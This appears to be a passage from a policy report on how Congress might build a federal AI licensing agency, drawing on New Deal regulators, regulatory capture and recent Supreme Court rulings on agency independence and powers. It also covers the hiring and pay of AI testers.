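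Moss and Carpenter call this kind of influence "corrosive" capture, in which firms try to reduce regulation instead of using it against competitors. They think it is now more common than the older kind. If that is true of AI, people who worry only about barriers to entry are preparing for the less likely problem. A licensing agency could face both kinds of capture, because a company that fought strict tests before they became law might defend them once it had spent the money needed to pass them.

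Regulators can also favour an industry without any improper pressure. In a chapter summarised by Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that officials who oversee a complex industry often need information that only the companies have. The officials' decisions may then look captured even when they are doing their best for the public. AI regulators seem likely to face this problem.

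### Safeguards

The airline case suggests that an AI licence should depend only on safety. An applicant should have to show that its model passes the required tests, not that the market needs another one. The law should also bar officials from limiting the number of licences. Radio officials had to choose between rivals because their signals could interfere with each other, but two AI companies can both hold a licence without this problem.

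Existing developers should not get permanent rights, but Congress could let them keep operating temporarily while the regulator examines their models, as it gave banks temporary deposit insurance in 1934. Three-month radio licences made station owners depend on politicians, while the airlines' unlimited certificates gave established firms a lasting advantage. A licence of a few years, with published grounds for renewal, would limit both problems. The regulator would still need a separate power to act quickly if a model proved dangerous.

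McNinch's record of outside contacts is worth copying, even though it failed at the FCC. It would work better if the agency published the record promptly and explained each decision, so that outsiders could compare the contacts with the explanations. That would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when people with access to the president argued over whether Anthropic could release its models.

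Moss and Carpenter list other defences that researchers have studied or proposed:

- **Independent experts.** An agency can use academic advisers and develop its own specialists. The law professor James Kwak also suggests appointing official "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view inside the agency. For AI, many of these advisers would need public funding to be independent of developers.
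- **Public representatives.** A consumer office can answer the industry's daily lobbying, which was the imbalance that worried Landis. It needs technical staff of its own, or it will have to rely on the companies' figures.
- **Press scrutiny.** Mine safety inspectors became stricter after widely reported disasters. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill after Politico published it. But reporters cannot examine what an agency keeps secret, and CAISI may not publish its assessments.
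- **Court review.** A judge can reject a decision that has no good evidence behind it. This helps a company that is refused a licence more than it helps the public, since people whom a weak test puts at risk may not be able to sue until they have suffered harm.
- **White House review.** The president's regulatory office already checks the costs and benefits of major rules, and two of the book's contributors want it to question agencies that fail to act. It deals with many industries, so no single one can easily capture it. But companies with friends in the White House could use the review to block a rule they had failed to stop at the agency.
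- **Several regulators.** A company finds it harder to win over two agencies than one. McCarty's argument points the other way for complex industries, because dividing scarce experts can leave every agency more dependent on the companies. With as few testers as the government has now, that is a strong reason to keep AI testing in one place.

None of these defences would have opened the airline industry while the 1938 Act still required new airlines to prove that the public needed them. Congress can most easily avoid such a requirement when it writes the licensing law, before any company has a licence to protect.

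## What the law now allows a new agency to do

Congress could not simply copy the licensing laws of 1934 and 1938, even with better safeguards. Agencies now take much longer to make major rules, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has limited what they may decide and how they may punish companies. In June 2026 the Court also ruled that presidents may dismiss commissioners over policy. Congress can satisfy most of these limits by drafting carefully, but the loss of commissioners' protection from dismissal is much harder to remedy.

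### How agencies got a common procedure

In the 1930s each agency largely chose its own way of making rules, and some changed their method from one rule to the next. Officials increasingly asked outsiders for written comments or met them in conferences, according to *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026). But the officials chose whom to consult, mostly organised industries and recognised experts. Critics at the time worried that the process was too closed.

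Lawyers had broader complaints. The American Bar Association set up a committee on the subject in May 1933, two months after Roosevelt took office. According to Kovacs's *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act*, the committee's main concerns were that agencies combined the work of lawmaker, prosecutor and judge, gave people too little protection in individual cases, and faced too little review in court. By 1938 its chairman, Roscoe Pound of Harvard Law School, was warning of "administrative absolutism" and comparing American agencies with European dictatorships.

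That charge was extreme, but the fear behind it was common. In a 1936 poll, 45 percent of respondents thought Roosevelt's policies could lead to a dictatorship, and in 1938 he released a letter saying "I have no inclination to be a dictator." Landis had made the critics' case easier by praising an able administrator who had barely read the statutes he carried out.

At the end of 1940 Congress passed the Walter–Logan bill, which would have put agencies under much tighter legal control. Roosevelt vetoed it on 18 December, complaining that many lawyers preferred "the stately ritual of the courts". He asked Congress to wait for a committee that his attorney general had set up the year before.

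Dean Acheson, a lawyer and former Treasury official, chaired that committee. Its staff studied about three dozen agencies and programmes, and it reported in January 1941. Most of its eleven members had held senior legal posts in the New Deal, yet they split seven to four. The majority proposed a bill of about 12 pages, and three of the other four members proposed a stricter code of about 30 pages. Preparations for war pushed both drafts aside, but Rabkin's *The Origins of the APA* argues that the eventual law owed far more to the stricter code.

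The war made a compromise easier. Mechanick describes how the Office of Price Administration rationed more than 90 percent of consumer goods, banned the sale of sliced bread and issued a 40,000-word order on butchering beef. Blunders like these made liberals more willing to restrain agencies. Conservatives had wanted strict court review when most judges were on their side, but after Roosevelt had appointed so many judges, they feared that liberal courts would use it against a future conservative administration.

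Both chambers of Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) by voice vote in 1946, with no recorded opposition. Rabkin objects to histories that treat the argument over procedure as a cover for the argument over the New Deal, because critics like Pound were sincerely worried about the rule of law. That worry may explain what the critics wanted, but the change in the courts better explains why both sides settled in 1946.

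### Notice and comment

Under the APA, an agency making a binding rule must first publish a notice in the *Federal Register* with its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. Anyone may then send written comments. The agency must consider them and publish "a concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. An agency can issue guidance on how it reads the law without a comment period, but guidance does not bind companies as a rule does.

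Suppose an AI agency wanted every developer to test whether its models could help someone make a pathogen. It would publish the proposed test, and a biologist might reply that the test missed an important step in growing a virus. The agency would have to respond to that objection before making the test compulsory. This is an improvement on the 1930s, when the biologist might never have heard about the proposal.

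Rulemaking can also be very slow. Caputo gives the example of a recent air-quality standard for fine particles. Officials took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. The number of comments suggests that the rule was unusually controversial, so the delay may not be typical, but its causes are general. Supreme Court decisions in 1971 and 1983 required agencies to show that they had considered the relevant factors and reasonable alternatives. Companies therefore write comments to prepare for lawsuits, and agencies write long replies to win them. Since 1981, a White House office has also reviewed major rules, and in 2025 President Trump extended its review to many independent agencies.

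AI developers could release several generations of models in three years. Congress could avoid some of the delay, because the APA's procedures do not apply when another statute sets different ones. For example, it could put the first list of tests in the AI law itself and let the agency update the list after a comment period of a few weeks. The tests would then contain more mistakes, since outsiders would have less time to find them.

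### *Humphrey's Executor*

The old protection for commissioners came from a dispute over William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman with ties to timber companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had investigated. He joined the FTC in 1925 and publicly called it "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury", according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and asked Humphrey to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt fired him two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

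Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. But on 27 May 1935, the day it decided *Schechter*, the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. The justices reasoned that a postmaster's work was purely executive, while the FTC's was partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial". The FTC reported to Congress, filled in the meaning of "unfair methods of competition", and decided charges against companies. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners.

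Landis was delighted with the decision and Roosevelt was furious. Congress later created many more agencies with the same protection. But the facts of the case show that independence can protect an opponent of regulation as easily as a supporter.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three.

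Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to a president. A president cannot carry out every law alone, he reasoned, and voters can hold the president responsible for what subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts found support in a 1789 debate, when the first Congress set up the first departments and accepted that the president could remove the officials who led them.

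*Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had protected only officials who exercised "no part of the executive power". The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and later decisions had classed each of these as executive work. Roberts therefore concluded that the FTC failed the test in *Humphrey's Executor* itself. He added that nobody knew which other agencies the decision covered, and overruled whatever was left of it.

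After the ruling, Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and Roberts cited an earlier case that counted investigating and informing as such work. He did not decide whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court also did not say whether the decision affects rules and penalties that independent agencies have already issued. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the Court effectively overruled other precedents too.

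### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Under the law, a president may remove a governor "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices held that courts could review the president's reasons and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to reply. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing her.

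They also upheld the governors' protection itself, although the government had not challenged it. They reasoned that the Federal Reserve was the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had managed the currency largely free of presidential control in the country's early decades. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

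An AI commission would have trouble using this exception because it would need a similar historical precedent. The closest may be a board of steamboat inspectors that, according to Mechanick, made safety rules in the mid-nineteenth century. But that board was created decades after the country's founding and reported to the Treasury secretary.

### The dissent and the defences

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing in *Slaughter* for herself and two colleagues, argued that the Constitution does not say how presidents may remove officials and that the founders disagreed about it. Congresses and presidents had created protected commissions since the railway commission of 1887, and she thought the Court should have respected that practice. In her view, some decisions, such as those about nuclear energy and chemical hazards, should depend on expertise and not on who is in favour with the president.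 *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes her complaint that six justices had decided to settle "one of the oldest debates in American history" by themselves. She also asked why only monetary policy deserved an exception.

Defenders of the ruling mainly argue that it makes government answerable. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Smith (2026), writing about *Trump v. Slaughter* in the conservative *Daily Signal*, stresses that the power to fire officials belongs to any president, so Democratic presidents will have it too.

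Defenders also argue that commissioners were never independent of politics, and that protecting them from the president only made them more dependent on Congress. The early FCC's deference to congressmen supports this, and so does Humphrey's career. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, wrote that Humphrey seemed to have got his job through party loyalty more than expertise and lost it for political reasons.

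The majority's argument works better for large choices than for technical ones. Voters may well punish a president who allows the release of a dangerous model, but few will hear that an official lowered the passing score on a test. Presidential control also does not guarantee that anyone can see who made a decision. In the summer of 2026, the president could fire at will all the officials deciding whether Anthropic could offer its models, yet reporters had to piece together which of them had prevailed.

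Gorsuch worried that the president could now direct all the commissions against the same company. A business that survived an FCC investigation might next face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices. Congress had given the commissions power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them. Congress could take those powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A legislature that gives a new AI agency too much power may therefore find the mistake very hard to correct.

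### Four limits on an agency's powers

*Loper Bright* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience. For the previous forty years, under *Chevron*, they had accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge. If an AI law covered "frontier models" without defining them, a judge would now decide whether the term included a small model trained on a large one's outputs. Congress can reduce the risk that a judge will reject the agency's reading by defining the term itself or by expressly telling the agency to define it within stated limits.

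Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to cut emissions partly by shifting electricity production away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise it. CAISI could not turn a general instruction to promote safe AI into a licensing system, because a court would almost certainly ask where Congress had approved one. A new statute should state explicitly that the agency may delay or block a model's release.

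In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial if the agency wants to fine them. The SEC had been imposing such fines through its own judges. The decision did not end all in-house penalties, and an older ruling that allows them for workplace safety still stands. But a new AI agency that relied on in-house fines would probably spend its first years defending them. Suing in federal court, where the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025, would be safer.

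*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most encouraging of these cases for a new regulator. Opponents of a telephone-subsidy fund asked the Court to revive the nondelegation doctrine and strike down the charges that finance the fund. The Court refused, asking only whether Congress had given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. No statute has failed that test since 1935. Telephone companies pay the charges, so the decision also helps agencies that depend on fees from industry. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch argued that the Court should apply the doctrine more strictly because the president controls the agencies that receive these powers. No other justice joined his opinion, but a cautious drafter would still put clear limits in the statute.

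### Caputo's explanation

Caputo sees a common purpose in most of these decisions. He traces the capability-accountability trap, the trade-off between expertise and outside control, to 1887. He thinks expert agencies lack "scrutability", the ease with which overseers can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

On this account, judges could not check whether an agency was right, so they checked instead whether it had followed a proper procedure. The law adopted this approach three times: for the railway commissions, for the New Deal agencies with the APA, and for environmental science with *Chevron*. New procedures accumulated on top of the old ones. Large companies learned to use them, while ordinary people found government harder to understand. Caputo's example of the resulting burden is the air-quality standard.

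He reads the recent cases as an attempt to move decisions to people whom the public can identify and judges can understand. *Loper Bright* leaves questions about what a statute means to judges, the major questions cases send large choices back to Congress, and *Slaughter* makes the president responsible for the commissions. This reading also explains why the Court sometimes helps agencies. In a 2025 case about a railway project, it told judges to defer to agencies on how much environmental analysis to do, which cut paperwork.

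Caputo agrees with the Court about the problem but not about the solution, because a technical question does not become easier when a less expert body answers it. He hopes AI tools could ease the trade-off by making it easier to explain agencies' work to outsiders. Under his proposal, agencies would keep a file on each AI system they used, including its purpose and test results, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited those systems properly.

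The theory fits the cases well, but perhaps too easily, because almost any decision can count as making government simpler in some respect. The New Deal record also suggests that the trade-off is not always severe. The FDIC's solvency test of 1933 was simple enough for outsiders to understand, yet it let the agency screen thousands of banks. AI regulators may not find a test that simple for dangerous abilities, but they could still make some duties very easy to check, such as a developer's duty to file its results on time.

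### An AI commission on the 1934 pattern

If Congress modeled an AI law on its 1934 statutes, the law would create a commission of five members, at most three from one party. They would serve fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for neglect or misconduct. The commission would make whatever rules public safety required, fine developers after its own hearings, and charge them a fee to cover its costs. No court has ruled on such a commission, so this section's conclusions are inferences from cases about other industries.

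| Feature | Would it survive? | Substitute or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Yes, but the president could end them early | Senate confirmation and special voting rules |
| Protection from dismissal | No, if the commission makes or enforces rules | A separate independent body that only tests and reports |
| Broad mandate | Probably, but not for major powers it fails to mention | A list of specific powers |
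| Last word on unclear terms | No | Definitions in the statute, or an express instruction to define terms |
| In-house fines | Probably not | Lawsuits in federal court |
| Industry fees | Probably | A formula and a purpose set by Congress |

The SEC statute of 1934 does not mention dismissal. Courts and presidents generally treated the commissioners as protected anyway, but after *Slaughter* that custom offers them little protection. A president who wants to keep a commissioner after a fixed term ends must still go back to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority of commissioners for important decisions. If a decision needed four of five votes, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree.

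But a president who wanted no regulation could fire the two minority members and paralyse the commission, much as Wilcox's dismissal paralysed the NLRB. The law could instead require four votes only for weakening a safety standard or excusing a failed test, and a simple majority for enforcing existing rules. Firing the minority would then leave the old standards in force, though the president could still appoint commissioners who did not enforce them.

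**Protection from dismissal.** The most promising substitute for this protection is to separate testing from licensing. Congress could set up an independent testing office to advise it, with a director the president could not remove. The office would test models and publish its findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A second agency, under the president, would decide how to act on the results. The president could ignore the office's warnings but could not easily hide them, whereas in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

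The testing office's powers would have to be narrow. If a failed test automatically blocked a model, a court might find that the office was executing the law. In 1986 the Court struck down a statute that let the comptroller general, an officer of Congress, dictate budget cuts to the president. The office would also need access to unreleased models, and *Slaughter* does not settle whether an independent body could force a private company to provide it. It would be safer for the licensing agency to demand access and for the law to require the agency to share the model with the testers. A hostile president could obstruct this only by openly disobeying the statute.

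The licensing agency's own experts would have less job security. In 2026 the administration moved tens of thousands of federal posts into a category whose holders it can fire at will, arguing that their work influences policy. Congress could use the AI law to exclude people who run tests from that category. But the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may also raise questions about job protection for ordinary civil servants.

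**Broad mandate.** An instruction to make AI safe would not clearly authorise the commission's strongest measures. The statute should explicitly let the commission require tests, demand documents, inspect computers, delay a release, and order a developer to withdraw a model. It can be much more flexible about facts that change. For example, Congress might fix the purpose of a threshold, such as catching models that could seriously help in a cyberattack, and let the commission adjust the number each year. A list of powers will have gaps, though, and the commission would have to ask Congress to fill them.

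**Fines.** A jury could decide fairly easily whether a developer had skipped a required test or concealed a result, but it would struggle to decide whether a model was unreasonably dangerous, especially after weeks of testimony from rival experts. The law should therefore attach fines mainly to duties whose breach is easy to prove. For a dangerous model, the power to suspend a licence would matter more than a fine, and the Supreme Court did not decide in *Jarkesy* whether a jury must hear suspension cases.

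**Industry fees.** Charging the industry fees would let the commission operate without waiting for Congress to fund it each year, as it did for the FDIC. But Gorsuch points out that control over spending is one of the few tools Congress still has to influence how a president uses delegated powers. If an AI commission were funded entirely by fees, a president could direct it with little check from Congress. One compromise would be to fund the testing office through a permanent levy and require the licensing agency to ask Congress for its budget every year.

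## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI

An AI agency could meet every legal requirement and still fail because it lacked staff or information, or came to serve the companies it regulated. The records of nine New Deal agencies help show which early choices made such failures more or less likely. The entries on capture are rough judgements, since scholars have tested few of these agencies against a strict definition of it.

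| Agency | Staff and expertise at the start | Source of information | Main power | Funding | Result in court | Capture | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | New staff, mostly from business | Trade associations | Approve industry codes | Appropriations; fees for code authorities | Lost unanimously, 1935 | Strong from the start | 1933–35 |
| AAA | Farm economists and county agents | The department's crop records | Pay farmers to plant less | Tax on processors, later general funds | Lost in 1936; successor programme won in 1942 | Landlords prevailed over tenants | 1938 law still in effect in 1983 |
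| FDIC | Borrowed and newly hired bank examiners | Its own examinations | Grant or refuse insurance | Government capital, then a levy on banks | No major constitutional case | Little sign in the 1930s | 1933 to now |
| SEC | The FTC's securities staff | Compulsory filings, privately audited | Stop sales of securities; sue | Appropriations | Lost in 1936, won the main test in 1938 | Disputed | 1934 to now |
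| FCC | Staff of a weak radio commission | Applicants and their lawyers | Grant licences | Appropriations | Won in 1943 | Substantial, except under Fly | 1934 to now |
| NLRB | Decisions of two earlier boards; lawyers and economists | Workers' charges, subpoenas, hearings | Issue orders that courts enforce | Appropriations | Won its main cases 5–4, 1937 | Employers alleged bias towards labour | 1935 to now |
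| Coal commission | New staff, helped by producers' boards | Producers' boards | Set minimum prices | Appropriations | Won in 1940 | The law itself protected prices | 1937–39; law lapsed in 1943 |
| FDA | Inspectors and chemists already at work | Companies' safety studies | Delay or refuse new drugs | Appropriations; company fees since 1992 | No major constitutional case | Disputed | Before 1938 to now |
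| CAB | Staff from the Commerce Department's aviation bureau | Airlines' applications and reports | Control routes and fares | Appropriations | No major defeat | Strong, and partly written into the law | 1938–1985 |

### Patterns and exceptions

Agencies that took over a working organisation generally started well. The AAA, the SEC and the FDA all had people who knew the industry before the new law passed, but the NRA did not. The FCC was an exception because its predecessor had taught politicians and radio lawyers that they could influence licences, and they carried on doing so after it became the FCC. An existing body is therefore worth building on only if it has good habits as well as experience.

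Narrow first duties also helped. Bank examiners checked solvency and drug reviewers checked safety, while the NRA tried to reorganise almost every industry at once. The NLRB was the exception. Its law covered employers in most industries, but it survived and kept the job manageable by choosing its early cases carefully. Narrow duties did not prevent capture, though. The CAB regulated a single industry and protected its established firms for forty years.

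The third pattern is that orders work better when a court will enforce them, as the labour boards of 1933 and 1934 learned when employers ignored their orders. But the AAA got results mostly by paying farmers who agreed to take part, and banks accepted FDIC examiners because they wanted deposit insurance. A regulator without strong legal powers can succeed if it has something firms want. CAISI has little to offer them, although Thomas's proposal to tie federal purchases to its guidelines would help.

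Preparing for litigation worked well for the NLRB, and for the SEC when it defended the utility law. But the SEC's lawyers had also thought *Jones* was a good test case, and they lost it, which shows that an agency can't control how judges will see its conduct even when it picks the case.

The NRA, the coal commission and the early FCC all got much of their information from the firms they regulated or those firms' representatives, and all three had trouble with industry influence. The FDA also relied on companies' studies, but it could hold a drug back until the company sent better evidence, and its staff could judge what they received. Relying on companies for data seems most dangerous when the regulator cannot demand more data or understand what it gets.

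The cases show no clear link between how an agency was funded and how well it performed. Seven of the nine agencies relied mainly on appropriations, including some of the best and the worst. The other two had their own revenue. The levy on banks made the FDIC financially secure, but the tax on processors let the AAA's opponents challenge it in court.

### How much nine cases can prove

Nine agencies are too few to separate these influences. Treating an existing organisation, narrow duties, enforceable orders and a litigation plan as yes-or-no traits gives 16 possible combinations, so at least seven have no example.

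Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. If a trait had no influence, and each agency was as likely to have it as not, the trait would still match success or failure in at least seven of nine cases about 9 percent of the time. A historian who tried a dozen such traits could expect to find about one false pattern. The agencies were also not independent experiments, since they dealt with much the same politicians and judges, and Landis served on both the SEC and the CAB.

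The patterns are better supported within individual cases, where historical records show how a cause worked. For example, AAA officials used crop records to calculate each farmer's payment, so we know those records mattered without comparing the AAA with other agencies.

The choice of cases also favors famous agencies. Five of the nine still exist, but Caputo counts more than 20 new agencies in 1933 and 1934 alone, and few people now study most of them. Many handed out loans or relief and would teach little about regulation. Still, if a forgotten regulator had an experienced staff and narrow duties and collapsed anyway, the first two patterns would be weaker than they look. Surviving agencies also have former staff who like to explain their success, and much of the praise for Fly's lawyers at the FCC comes from such recollections.

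The Supreme Court's shift in 1937 makes the legal lessons especially uncertain. If Justice Roberts had voted the other way in the NLRB's manufacturing cases, historians might now cite the Board as proof that careful drafting could not save a New Deal agency. The later victories of the coal and farm laws are also hard to interpret, because by then Congress had fixed some of their defects and Roosevelt had replaced most of the justices. The NRA's defeat had less to do with timing, since even the justices friendliest to the New Deal voted against it.

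Lessons about staff and information depend much less on the Court. The FDIC examined its banks and the FDA recovered the poisonous elixir without first needing a favourable ruling.

### Whether later agencies would teach more

People who look for precedents for AI regulation have mostly picked them by intuition. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried a more systematic search for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They scored federal agencies on five measures:

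- the number of binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in an agency's regulations
- the share of its staff with doctorates
- its fines on large companies since 2000
- how often its regulations mention risk assessment
- how often they mention the analysis of uncertainty

The researchers also tried to measure attention to rare disasters, but dropped the measure because its results were not valid. This is a serious gap because rare disasters are the main reason many people want an AI regulator.

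The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, ranked first. On a scale where the top agency scores 1, the Federal Reserve came second with 0.54, and the average was 0.03. The SEC, FDIC, FCC and FDA were also in the top 5 percent, so a systematic search still leads to several New Deal agencies.

However, the scores contain no data from the 1930s and describe these agencies after decades of growth. Three of the five measures count words in regulations, which favours agencies with long rulebooks. The FCC made the list even though the researchers found none of its regulations intuitively relevant to AI, and a hemp-growing programme ranked among the highest-scoring individual regulations. The FDA probably scores too low on enforcement, because it usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer their results only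 as a list of cases worth studying.

The EPA would be an uneven model. One of the five experts the researchers interviewed called it "just the best at risk regulation, period". But Caputo uses an EPA air-quality standard to show how slow rulemaking has become. AI regulators might copy how the EPA assesses uncertain hazards but look elsewhere for ways to act quickly.

Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* studies how more recent agencies began, including the EPA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FCC's Space Bureau. Most combined existing government units, often after an obvious crisis. Small agencies were easier to create than large ones, and large ones could cause confusion if their scope was unclear. These findings broadly agree with the New Deal record. But Kelly wrote the study in four weeks for a course on AI governance, and it covers only agencies that were created. Finding out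 how often a crisis leads to a new agency would also require studying crises after which Congress created none.

Later agencies probably offer more lessons than New Deal ones about testing complicated technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches both ranked in the top 5 percent in the 2024 search, and both examine hazardous projects before they go ahead. They have also worked under modern procedural law, which no agency faced in 1933. The New Deal is still the better source on how to set up a regulator within months.

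### How AI differs

Bank examiners in 1933 could go on using methods they had learned years before. IFP expects that good AI tests could also run for many years before needing major updates. That seems optimistic, because even an unchanged test needs skilled people to run it on each new model. By IFP's own account, testers must experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

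Most of those people work for a few companies, which keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors. Banks had no such monopoly on expertise in 1933. According to IFP, officials get infrequent briefings with little technical detail. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other essential systems from hackers, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

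Some of the most important AI tests also need classified information, such as tests of whether a model could break into a government network. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says the testing centre employs only US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because only people with clearances can check a classified test.

Foreign models limit what a domestic licence can achieve. The CAB could ground an unlicensed airline, but an American regulator cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model for anyone to download. The regulator can test the model and warn people about it, and the law could forbid American companies to host it. Strict rules for American developers will prevent less harm if equally dangerous foreign models are freely available, but they would still matter for American models that are well ahead of foreign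 ones.

### Hiring and pay for AI experts

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, announced Tech Force, a programme to recruit technologists. More than 300,000 people had left the government that year. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 recruits by the end of March, mostly on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000.

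Tech Force had hired about 200 people by late May 2026, but only about ten had started work, FedScoop reported. The total had reached 500 by November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that recruits serve for one or two years across the whole government, and that many work on ordinary software, data or project management. Few are likely to be available to test advanced models. The FDIC assembled a larger force in three months, mostly because it could borrow trained people.

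Pay is a bigger obstacle than it was in the Depression. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often receive twice the maximum for most federal employees, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. The ordinary federal scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, so those multiples come to roughly $390,000 and $980,000. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also finds that federal pay is a fraction of what even a typical AI specialist can earn.

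The government can pay more in special cases. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) explains that the agency can approve salaries of up to $253,100 for critical posts, and that the president can go higher. President Trump has allowed up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people, but they are to run investment programmes in areas such as critical minerals. The law permits 800 critical posts, so a president could perhaps offer similar pay to AI testers without waiting for Congress. Such pay would roughly match an AI company's offer to a new graduate, but not to a senior researcher.

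OPM also lets some recruits take leave from a private employer and keep the deferred pay they have earned there. This is a cheap way to attract people, but recruiting AI testers from developers already creates a conflict of interest, and letting them keep deferred pay would add a financial stake.

CAISI has too little money to hire many people even at ordinary federal salaries. IFP estimates that a technical employee paid $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. CAISI's $10 million appropriation would cover fewer than 30 such employees, with nothing left for computing. At the end of September, NIST listed six teams at the centre, none of which was hiring. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, while IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

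The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) says that paying hundreds of specialists what companies pay would be "prohibitively expensive" and probably impossible under present salary limits. It therefore recommends preparing to bring in outside experts for short periods during a crisis, since ordinary federal hiring takes months. The cost objection is weaker if the industry pays. Paying 200 testers $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, far beyond CAISI's means but well under the budget of the PCAOB, the audit regulator, which companies fund through fees. Congress would still have to lift the salary limits.

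A contractor could also employ the experts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a laboratory run by an outside organisation, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and would work closely with CAISI. A small one with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced, so Congress could not rely on creating one during an emergency.

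The federation notes that many leading AI researchers have sought university posts at much lower pay, because universities let them choose their questions and publish the answers. The government could offer the same freedom, but the administration gave up one of the few advantages a public employer has over an AI company when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### The case against a new agency

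Some people would rather not create a new agency, given how hard it would be to staff. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) advises Congress against creating any new federal body to make rules for AI. It favors existing regulators who know their industries, along with industry-led standards. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses that position as part of a light-touch policy that would give companies clear rules.

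The AAA started inside a department that already understood farming, which offers some support for relying on existing regulators. A bank regulator, for example, knows more about lending than a new AI agency would, and could judge whether a bank's AI system was refusing loans unfairly.

Existing laws also reach further than many people assume. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) makes more than 80 recommendations for using them in areas such as labour, education, housing and finance. It also calls for new legislation, and it does not assess how its ideas would fare in court. It reports that when the first Trump administration asked agencies to list the powers they could use on AI, only the health department seems to have answered in detail. Agencies with other priorities may leave such powers unused.

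Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that separate decisions by many regulators do not add up to a national policy. It points out that the FTC still works mainly under a law from 1914, and calls for a specialised agency with well-paid experts. The argument is strongest for dangers that belong to no single industry, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, and weaker for lending or medical devices, where a specialised AI agency might duplicate the work of existing regulators.

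Relying on old laws is also legally risky. In the Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, which summarises a panel discussion held during the Biden administration, Eli Nachmany warns that the major questions doctrine limits what agencies can do about AI under existing statutes. Congress may therefore need to pass an AI law even if it uses existing regulators instead of creating a new agency.

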